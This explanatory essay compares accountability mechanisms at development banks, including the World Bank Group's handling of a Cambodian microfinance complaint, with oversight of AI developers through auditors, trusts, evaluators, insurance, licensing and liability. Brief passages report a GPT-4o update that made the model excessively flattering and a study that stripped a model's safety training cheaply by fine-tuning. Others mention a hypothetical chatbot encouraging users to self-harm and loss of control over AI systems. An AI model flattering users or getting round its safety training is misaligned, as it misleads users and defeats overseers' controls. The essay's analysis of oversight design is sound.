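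The benefits office in the earlier example expects to wrongly refuse 1,200 people a year and budgets $600,000 to pay each of them $500 on top of their unpaid benefits. If the software costs $1 million a year, the office could hold back 10% of the price until an independent reviewer has checked a sample of refusals. This would give the developer a reason to reduce errors, but the $100,000 would cover only a sixth of the $500 payments, and the office would have to budget for the rest. It could send the $500 automatically with each corrected decision so that nobody has to sue for it.

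Developers of general-purpose models cannot estimate their victims this way, so a shared fund would suit them better. The United States has one for vaccines. Since 1988 it has taxed each dose, now at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, and used the money to compensate people with certain injuries. Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Officials keep a table of injuries that they presume a vaccine caused if symptoms appear within a set period. A similar table would be hard to write for AI because, for example, someone who loses savings to a fraudulent phone call may never learn whether the caller used a model or which company developed it.

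## Who the complaints body answers to

An independent accountability mechanism (IAM) investigates the institution that pays its staff, so its independence can never be complete. The people who design these bodies try instead to block particular kinds of pressure:

| Protection | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The IAM reports to the board, not to management | Managers could rewrite findings about their own work |
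| The board appoints the head | The bank's president could choose somebody friendly |
| The head serves one fixed term | The head might soften a finding to win a second term |
| The head can never work for the bank afterward | The head might avoid offending a future employer |
| The board sets the budget | Managers could cut the money for an awkward investigation |
| The IAM can open cases itself | Nobody would investigate harm to people who are afraid to complain |
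| Reports come out by a fixed date | The board could hold back an embarrassing report |
| The IAM monitors the action plan | Management could declare its own promises complete |

The World Bank Group adopted these protections gradually and unevenly. The 1993 resolution that created the Inspection Panel limits its members to a single five-year term and bars them from ever working for the Bank Group afterward. But the CAO, which covers the private-sector arms, reported to the Group's president until 2021. The CAO can open its own cases and monitor action plans, whereas the Panel depends on the board for both.

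Even a well-protected complaints body can struggle to do its work. The IFC's board held back a CAO report on abuses at a Liberian rubber company for more than a year, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report*. The law firm Freshfields examined whether the IFC had interfered with the CAO's investigation of the Bridge schools in Kenya. It found no intent to obstruct but concluded that the IFC could have cooperated faster and more rigorously.

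None of these protections determines who decides what the bank's rules cover. An investigator can find that the bank broke a rule only if the rule applies, and the outcome of a 2026 case about small loans in Cambodia depended on which rules applied.

### Eighteen borrowers in Cambodia

In February 2022 two Cambodian groups, LICADHO and Equitable Cambodia, complained to the CAO on behalf of people who had borrowed from six lenders. The IFC had financed some of the lenders directly and others through investment funds. One borrower later dropped out of contact, leaving 18. The borrowers feared reprisals and asked the CAO to keep their names secret.

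Microfinance started as small loans to poor people without collateral, often made to groups whose members guaranteed one another's repayments. In Cambodia it became a large commercial industry in which lenders usually take a land title as security. The average loan there grew from $409 in 2006 to $4,578 in 2023, almost twice the country's annual output per person.

In CAO's *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC’s Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025), 15 of the 18 borrowers said they had lost income after selling land or other productive assets to repay their debts. Ten said they had taken children out of school and that all those children had started work. Six said they had cut back on food. All but one said loan officers had threatened them, for example with the police or the loss of their home.

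These were the borrowers' own accounts, which the CAO found credible partly because they matched what UN agencies, academics and campaign groups had found elsewhere in Cambodia. The IFC did not dispute that the borrowers had suffered serious harm, but it questioned how much came from its clients. Its *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026) noted that all 18 had also borrowed from other lenders, some since 2007. The lenders in the case had never seized the borrowers' land, although most borrowers said they had felt pressure to sell it.

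The CAO found that the IFC had rated all 13 of its investments as medium or low risk, despite published warnings about debt in Cambodia from 2009 onward. The IFC had accepted its clients' assurances that they posed no risk to Indigenous people's land. Seven of the 18 were Indigenous, and they had sold plots that overlapped with their community's shared land. The IFC had also confirmed that the lenders had complaint channels without checking whether the channels worked. Only one of the 18 had known about a channel and used it.

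### What the IFC's rules covered

The CAO judged these failures against the IFC's sustainability policy and its Performance Standards. IFC management replied that neither applies to lending and debt collection.

Suppose a farmer pledges her land for a loan and plants cassava. According to management, growing the cassava is the "business activity" that the IFC supports, so the rules would cover pesticide that runs into a neighbor's well, but not a loan officer who presses the farmer to sell her land after a drought.

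Management's best evidence was a footnote in the policy, which defines social impacts as impacts on the "surrounding community and workers" and does not mention customers. The IFC said it dealt with the treatment of borrowers separately, through client protection principles on matters such as excessive debt and fair collection. The Asian Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development had recently limited consumer protection under their own environmental and social rules to product safety, though the European Investment Bank took a broader view. Management also pointed out that the CAO may judge whether the IFC follows its policies but not whether the policies are adequate. In its view, the CAO was adding a new rule and applying it to old investments.

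The CAO replied that the policy covers every project risk that it does not specifically exclude, and that it does not exclude borrowers. The policy commits the IFC to ensure that the costs of development do not fall disproportionately on poor or vulnerable people. The IFC's list of things it will not finance mentions microfinance and bars activities that impinge on Indigenous land without the people's documented consent. Management answered that this clause concerns the business a borrower runs, not the collateral for the loan. It added that stopping Indigenous people from pledging or selling land could cut them off from credit.

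Both readings are reasonable. Management's footnote is specific, while the CAO relied heavily on broad commitments. But under management's reading, the rules would oddly protect the farmer's neighbors from harm caused by her cassava better than they would protect her from a lender that the IFC chose to finance.

The separate principles could have filled this gap if the IFC had enforced them. The CAO found that the IFC reviewed lenders' policies before investing but did not monitor afterward whether lenders followed them. Management said it checked samples of loan files and visited clients every year, but accepted that its monitoring needed strengthening.

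The board could have settled the question in 2023. After the CAO decided to investigate that June, management asked the board to review the decision, arguing that the rules did not cover borrowers. The board had ten working days to let the investigation proceed, stop it or take more time, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cambodia*. Management withdrew its request a month later, and the CAO investigated for two more years without a board ruling on whether the rules covered borrowers.

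### The board overrules its investigator

In February 2026 IFC management denied any noncompliance and so declined to prepare the usual action plan. The board approved management's response on 23 June and announced the next day that there had been "no policy noncompliance". It also approved a "Special Management Action Plan" as an exception, so the borrowers would still get some help.

Under the plan described in the IFC board's statement, the IFC will hire a local facilitator to help the 18 borrowers seek new loan terms, such as later payments or lower interest. It will also help them use Cambodia's existing complaint services, support the creation of a financial ombudsman, and improve a certification program for about 65,000 loan officers. The CAO will monitor the help given to the 18 borrowers.

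Eleven of the 18 had told the IFC that they still owed money to lenders in the case, so the plan's new loan terms offer little to the other seven. The new terms also do not return anyone's land. Human Rights Watch (2026) criticized the plan for leaving out compensation, debt relief and the return of land, and for sending borrowers back to complaint channels that it considers ineffective. The IFC responded that some of the national services did not exist when the borrowers complained. One of them, the Financial Consumer Center, received 276 complaints in the first nine months of 2025 and resolved 81% of them.

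The board did not publish a detailed interpretation of the policy. In its statement, it emphasized the benefits of microfinance, which it said had reached more than 400,000 very small businesses and 1.7 million farmers through the IFC's Cambodian clients. The board promised to discuss consumer protection in the coming months and again when the IFC updates its sustainability rules.

The board has a good argument that a change to the rules belongs in that update. Its members represent the governments that own the IFC, and they approved the policy. If an investigator could extend a policy to a whole industry, neither the IFC nor its clients could know in advance what they had to do.

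Critics were more worried about what the decision would mean for later cases. More than 60 organizations and experts signed a joint statement calling it a dangerous precedent. Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) described a "coup against the CAO". The signatories also wanted to know how each director had voted, according to Inclusive Development International's *World Bank Board Denies Recourse to Millions of Victims of Predatory Lending*. The concern about precedent is reasonable because management can now raise the same objection after any unwelcome finding, and the board that hears it approved the strategy the CAO is criticizing.

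Janine Ferretti, the CAO's director general, resigned on 25 June. She linked her departure to the board's decision but did not criticize the directors (Ferretti, 2026, *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti*). The board thanked her and said it remained committed to a strong, independent accountability mechanism.

The board also told the CAO to suspend its other cases on consumer protection in microfinance and to take no new ones until the directors had discussed the policy. CAO (2026) lists nine related cases in Cambodia and one in Rwanda. The published decision sets no date for ending the suspension. The board asked the CAO to find out whether 11 other Cambodian complainants would accept the same help as the 18 instead of an investigation.

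The suspension is harder to defend than the board's reading of the policy. It stopped cases before anyone had established what happened in them, even though the board itself thought the scope of the rules needed more discussion. The board could have let the CAO continue gathering facts and decided later which rules applied.

The board still accepts some of the CAO's findings. On 10 July it approved an action plan after a CAO investigation of the Karot hydropower project in Pakistan. The CAO's investigations can therefore still lead to action where everyone agrees that the rules apply.

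### Merging three bodies into one

Two weeks before the Cambodia decision, the World Bank Group's boards voted to merge the CAO with the Inspection Panel and the World Bank's Dispute Resolution Service. The Group's president, Ajay Banga, wants its institutions to work more closely. When the public and private arms finance the same project, affected people may not know which body to approach.

The boards asked two outside experts, Charles Di Leva and David Fairman, to study the idea. They considered options ranging from three separate bodies with more similar rules and shared resources to a single body for all complaints. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) mentions only one case since 2021, about a dam in Cameroon, that the CAO and the Dispute Resolution Service handled jointly. This suggests that overlap was a small problem in practice, though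 the number of joint cases does not include people who gave up because they could not work out where to complain. Stephanie Amoako of Accountability Counsel read the draft as showing that the existing bodies mostly worked well and that a merger was not strictly necessary.

The boards chose a single body, under one head, to handle compliance review, dispute resolution and advice. The Bretton Woods Project objects that the boards published the task force's final report only after voting, so outsiders could not see before the vote what had changed since the draft.

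Two law professors had proposed a different design in May. Daniel Bradlow, who had suggested an ombudsman for the Bank in 1993, and David Hunter wanted two bodies, each covering the whole Group. They set out the plan in IPS's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints*:

| | The boards' design | Bradlow and Hunter's design |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | Part of the single body | A separate panel of three that reports to the board |
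| Dispute resolution | Part of the single body | A separate office that reports to the Bank's president but can ask to meet the board |
| Leadership | One director general for five years | Panel members with staggered six-year terms, and a mediation professional for the other office |

Bradlow and Hunter argue that a three-member panel can resist pressure better than a single head and that a finding its members agree on is more credible. Staggered terms also keep experienced members on the panel when one leaves. But a single head can decide faster, and everyone knows who is responsible. Three members may also weaken a finding to reach agreement.

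A panel would not have prevented the outcome in Cambodia, because the board rejected the finding rather than pressuring the person who made it. In the 1990s, the board also refused several investigations that the three-member Inspection Panel had recommended. Bradlow and Hunter propose a mediator who reports to the president, hoping this will encourage the Bank to settle disputes earlier, but complainants may not trust someone who answers to the head of the institution they are complaining about.

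The new director general is Woochong Um, whose appointment the boards announced on 4 November. He will take office on 18 January 2027, according to *World Bank taps 2nd Korean vice president* (Choi, 2026). Um joined the Asian Development Bank in 1993 and was its managing director general from 2021 to 2024. He knows how a development bank works, but complainants may wonder how readily a former senior manager will fault other managers. The terms of the job should ease that concern. According to CAO's *Announcement of Recruitment Process* (2026), the director general reports to the boards, serves five years without renewal and cannot work for the Group afterward.

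The rest of the new body's independence depends on a policy that does not seem to have appeared by early December. The boards have promised "non-regression", meaning the new rules should not weaken the existing ones. This is hard to apply where the existing rules for public and private projects differ. For example, giving the whole body the CAO's power to open its own cases would strengthen oversight of public projects, but removing that power would weaken oversight of private ones.

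The board can also limit people's ability to complain without changing the policy. Early in 2026 it approved a Bhutanese hydropower project with money from both arms of the Group, but removed affected people's access to the CAO, according to TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026). The article, written by people who work with complainants, also criticizes agreements under which two banks finance a project but only one bank's complaints body can hear complaints about it. A promise of non-regression would do little for the people affected unless it covered such waivers and agreements.

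### Who can stop an AI overseer

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline comes from a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board. The trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly, so they should have less reason than ordinary shareholders to put profit first. Outside evaluators such as METR already review some companies' work.

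| Overseer | Who can overrule it | Who can dismiss it | Who can cut its money | Who decides what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Company leaders | Company leaders | Company leaders | Company leaders, subject to the accord's standards |
| Outside auditor | Company leaders can reject its advice | The company, unless the contract prevents it | The company | The contract and the accord's standards |
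| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The founders control most other shareholder votes | Whoever can amend the trust | A minor threat, since electing directors costs little | The trust's governing documents |
| METR | The developer can reject its findings | The developer can withdraw access | Its donors | Its agreement with the developer |

An internal safety team has almost none of an IAM's protections. A company could give the team's leader a fixed term and direct access to the board, so that managers could not quietly replace a leader who objected to a launch.

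An auditor works for a separate firm, but the company being audited chooses and pays that firm, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment with pollution auditors. The six companies could instead contribute to a common fund that assigns auditors to them. If they prefer to choose their own, each could sign a single multi-year contract with an audit firm and agree not to buy other services from it.

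They could also borrow a rule from financial auditing. A publicly traded American company must announce within four business days that its auditor has resigned or been dismissed, and must disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. A similar rule for safety auditors would give investors and regulators a reason to ask why a company had fired one, though it would not prevent the firing.

The accord's timing is also a problem. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first contracts may define the auditors' work before the standards do. The World Bank Group is likewise appointing a director general before finishing the policy that person will apply.

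The Long-Term Benefit Trust does not investigate complaints, as an IAM does, or review models. Its role is closer to that of the governments that appoint the World Bank's directors. Its influence depends on how much the directors it chooses know and what they do when managers and safety staff disagree. The Cambodia case is a warning, because outsiders had appointed the directors, who had a full investigation report but still sided with management.

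The trust can also be amended, although its power has no end date, Fortune reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). A share held through the seven founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything other than the directors the trust elects. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The trust's independence therefore depends partly on whose votes an amendment needs now, and on whether the founders' share counts among them.

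A developer cannot fire METR's staff or cut their salaries, and METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But METR needs access to models and internal documents, which the developer can refuse next time. METR could still publish an unfavorable judgment of Anthropic's August risk report, so this dependence does not rule out criticism. It may affect what an evaluator asks for or how hard it presses on points the company considers sensitive, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

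A publicly funded evaluator can still depend on developers for access to their models. The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, so no developer can close it, but the institute relies on voluntary agreements to test models before release. A legal right of access protects an evaluator better. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and fine a developer that refuses. But the Commission depends on governments and legislators for its budget and powers, and they may come under pressure to favor their own companies.

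Cambodia is one case, so it cannot show how often boards narrow the rules after an investigation. But the CAO had most of the usual protections and still lost, which is good evidence that an AI overseer also needs protection against late changes to what its rules cover. If an auditor found that a company's chatbot had encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves, the company might reply that the audit covers only catastrophic risks and that its consumer policy deals with users. The auditor would have documented a serious harm without establishing that anyone had broken a rule.

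The contract could require the company to raise such an objection within 30 days of receiving the auditor's plan of work. Someone who had no part in approving the chatbot would rule on the objection and publish the reasons. The company could still narrow the rules, but only for audits that had not yet begun.

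## Where AI systems differ from development projects

A development bank's road project has an outside funder, stays in one place and changes slowly, and most of the people it harms are still there to complain. Many AI systems differ in all of these ways. They are easier to review in one respect, because investigators can rerun their past decisions, which is impossible with a resettlement.

### Substitutes for the bank's money

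A bank can put pressure on a client for as long as the client wants its money. OHCHR reports that banks seldom end a project over broken safeguards, but the prospect of future loans can also influence clients. When the World Bank could not get Cambodia's cooperation over evictions around Boeung Kak Lake in Phnom Penh, it stopped new lending to the government. Shortly after the announcement, the prime minister granted land titles to more than 700 families still living there. The deal left out 61 other families, and nearly 3,500 have reportedly left since 2008 with inadequate compensation.

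Public buyers come closest to having this kind of leverage over AI companies. The US Office of Management and Budget's memo on buying AI, M-25-22, applies to purchases that agencies advertised after 1 October 2025, except national security purchases. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, agencies must decide at the outset whether a purchase involves high-impact AI, and their contracts must provide for testing before the award. According to the OECD, the memo also bans using non-public government data to train public models and requires protection against dependence on one vendor.

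These conditions mostly protect the agency rather than the people it makes decisions about. OHCHR suggests that loan contracts could let affected people enforce promises made for their benefit. An AI contract could do the same, for example by letting a claimant enforce a developer's promise to correct a known fault within ten days.

Insurers can also set conditions, but many are trying to avoid the risk. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to exclude generative AI from liability policies. It is not yet clear how many will use the exclusions, and some may charge more instead. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government policies to help build a proper insurance market.

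AI agents that pass an audit by the start-up AIUC could get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do, the company's co-founder told Fortune (2025). The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy this way, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The certification includes more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, which is a conflict of interest. But if it certifies a bad system, it may have to pay the claims, whereas the factory auditors in Gujarat lost nothing by reporting false measurements. This safeguard works only for harm that leads to a claim the policy covers.

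Some harm may also be too large to insure. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 share filing that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Cloud providers can cut off a customer's computing power. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Seven weeks later, Smith (2025) told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

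Microsoft acted much faster than development banks usually do, but it needed journalists to tell it what was happening. Its privacy commitments kept it from looking at the customer's data, so it worked from its own business records. The cutoff may not have ended the surveillance. Israeli officials said the unit had already backed up the data, according to Berger (2025) in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would keep the work from moving to the military's other Microsoft subscriptions. Berger also warns that no clear rules govern when a private company should cut off services to a customer in this way.

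Investors can pay in stages, as development banks do. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. That condition concerned ownership, but an investor could also make a payment depend on a completed safety audit. If the investor then withheld money the company needed, it would risk the value of its own shares.

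Development banks hold back money until protections are in place. Public agencies can do the same when they buy AI systems, but the practice applies poorly to a product that millions of people buy directly, because a regulator would need legal power to stop the sale.

### Small losses for scattered strangers

The residents of Kawaala in Kampala lived near one another, saw the same excavators and could meet to discuss a complaint. People harmed by the same software may have nothing else in common. Suppose a pricing model overcharges two million drivers by $15 a year each for car insurance. Together they lose $30 million a year, but few would spend an afternoon on a complaint about $15. If a road cost 200 families $30 million in total, each would lose an average of $150,000 and have a strong reason to organize.

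The banks' accountability mechanisms receive complaints about only a few percent of projects, and complaints are an even weaker way to detect scattered harm.

Scattered harm also makes compliance review more useful than mediation. At the banks, mediation produced more money for complainants, but a mediator cannot bring two million drivers together, and a mediated agreement covers only the people who take part. A compliance finding applies to everyone the project affects, including people who never complained. When software has harmed everyone in the same way, one investigation can establish the fault for all of them. Robodebt's unlawful debts all came from one faulty method, so lawyers could bring one claim for hundreds of thousands of people.

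Sharing software can also make a small error serious. Suppose five employers use five unrelated hiring tools, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five employers use the same tool and it treats each application alike, the chance is one in ten. An employer assessing only its own use would find a 10% error rate in both cases, so a regulator needs to know how many employers use the same tool.

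### Systems that change after the assessment

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and too ready to agree with users. The update had done well in automated tests and trials with users, although the model's behavior had felt slightly wrong to some of the company's expert testers. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

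Development banks put so much effort into assessment before approval partly because it is hard to stop a half-built dam. A developer can much more easily withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, so a fast response can make up for some assessment mistakes when the harm is reversible. This makes supervision, which the banks did poorly, more important. A duty to reassess after major updates helps, but it would miss changes of use that involve no update. For example, an office could buy a model to draft letters and then start asking it which claims to refuse.

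Giving reviewers continuous access would suit such systems better than a single assessment. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization for ongoing assessment. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this organization could see unredacted records at any time. The requirement would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years.

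Once anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, the developer cannot get the copies back, and users can remove the protections the developer added. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, by training it further on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own service, which the company could have restricted. Assessing a model with downloadable weights before release matters even more than assessing a dam in advance, because a bank can still stop paying for the dam.

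### Decisions that reviewers can replay

World Bank reviewers could not tell what had happened to relocated people in 27 of 44 projects. An agency that uses software to decide claims has much less excuse for not knowing, because it can save every claim, score and decision. Reviewers can then rerun, say, 20,000 past claims, changing only the applicant's nationality. If 300 approvals turn into refusals and only 40 refusals turn into approvals, the software is treating the new nationality worse, even if no applicant has noticed.

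Records can also reveal faults that patients were unlikely to discover. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues used one hospital's records to study software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software automatically selected for extra help, and removing the disparity would have raised that share to 46.5%. The developer confirmed the problem in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a correction.

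Culhane could not check many predictions in American impact statements because they were vague or nobody had kept the data. An agency buying software can avoid both problems by demanding a numerical prediction, such as a wrongful refusal rate below 2%, and checking it every month.

But somebody has to keep the records and let reviewers see them. The EU AI Act will require deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months is too short for many disputes over benefits. In Robodebt, for example, people had to find payslips from years earlier. Logs also don't show what happened to a family after a refusal, so reviewers still have to interview people. Replaying is less reliable for an AI agent that acts on live websites, because the websites change and the agent may choose different steps.

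### Catastrophes that compensation cannot repair

Complaint and compensation work only if someone survives to complain and money or land can repair at least some of the damage. They offer little protection if a terrorist uses a model to create a pandemic, or if developers lose control of a system and cannot shut it down. A complaints body also cannot learn from many small cases if the first serious case kills a million people.

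The threat of having to pay is also too weak to deter such risks. Suppose a disaster would cause $2 trillion of damage and has a one-in-200 chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $10 billion a year. If the company responsible has only $100 billion to lose, its expected loss is $500 million a year. A company that considered only its own money would therefore not spend $1 billion a year on a precaution that removed the whole risk.

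Complaints can still help before a disaster, but employees are usually best placed to make them. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report dangerous mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA rather than by the aviation regulator. California's law on frontier models protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. The banks' complaint bodies are a poor model for this because they hear from affected communities, not from staff who know about a danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

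### Licensing, liability and safety standards

Medicines are the clearest case for licensing. Before selling a new drug, a company must prove to the regulator that it is safe and works, usually through trials on progressively larger groups. In the early 1960s the US reviewer Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide because the company's safety evidence was inadequate, and she did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed it.

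A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a similar process for advanced AI. Developers would submit plans before development and need final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems that exceed human abilities across many fields, and pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator has its rules in place. Casar argued that companies do not set their own level of risk in any other industry. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the pair for taking the danger seriously but preferred a more measured approach.

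Congress is also considering weaker forms of control:

| Proposal | Who checks the model | How the government can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new federal department | It refuses approval |
| FRONTIER Act | A private verifier that the government licenses | The commerce secretary orders a suspension and must justify it at a hearing if the developer objects |
| Anthropic's draft | A private evaluator that certifies itself | The Commerce Department persuades a federal court |

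The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act within days if the danger were imminent. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticizes Anthropic's draft because it would require the court to consider how blocking a model could harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not require it to consider the harm of letting the model continue. He credits the draft with better provisions on companies' security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs that the draft left out some of what the company wants.

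The value of a license depends on the review behind it. The US aviation regulator delegated much of its certification work on the Boeing 737 Max to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes killed 346 people before authorities grounded the aircraft. The World Bank's board likewise had the power to refuse loans but almost never did. Licensing can also delay useful products and favor companies that can afford the process. These drawbacks are serious for an ordinary chatbot, but much easier to justify for a system that could kill thousands of people.

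Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it was not careless, so the company, rather than a regulator, has to work out which precautions are effective. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a system could have caused an uninsurable one. Companies would then pay for some of the risk before a catastrophe, but only if a smaller accident happened first. To deal with part of this problem in nuclear power, American law requires reactor owners to insure each site for $500 million and jointly cover larger accidents through a shared fund, up to about $16 billion in total. The law also caps their liability, so the public bears much of the risk beyond that.

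Safety standards from fields such as aviation are hard to apply to large AI models because nobody can yet work out a model's failure rate from its parts. For a large passenger aircraft, engineers must show that a failure that would cause a crash is likely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They calculate this mostly from the failure rates of parts they understand. Testing alone is a poor substitute. If a model passes a million random tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about three in a million, which would still allow about 3,000 failures a day at a billion daily requests. Random tests also don't account for attackers, who look for the worst requests.

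### Different rules for different harms

Legislators do not have to choose one of these systems for all AI. Aviation combines several. Regulators license the aircraft and the airline, separate investigators study crashes, and on international flights an airline must compensate an injured passenger up to a fixed limit without proof of negligence. A similar division for AI could look like this:

| Harm | Before use | Afterward |
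|---|---|---|
| A wrongly refused benefit | A pilot on real claims | Notice, appeal and a set payment |
| A small overcharge for millions of people | Tests on past decisions | Investigation without a complaint, and a group claim |
| An injury from diagnostic software | Safety standards and compulsory insurance | Strict liability |
| Mass deaths or loss of control | A license | Power to halt the system, and protection for employees who report danger |

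The categories would overlap, because the same general-purpose model might refuse a benefit claim, misread a medical scan and help somebody make a weapon. The FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports almost the same threshold in Anthropic's draft. A chatbot that encouraged 40 people to harm themselves in separate conversations would fall below the threshold, so other laws would have to cover that harm.

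Approval under one law can also limit claims under another. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks many injury claims under state law. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on catastrophic AI risk but keep generally applicable laws and states' own purchasing rules. An AI licensing law would need an equally clear provision that a license does not prevent injured people from claiming compensation.
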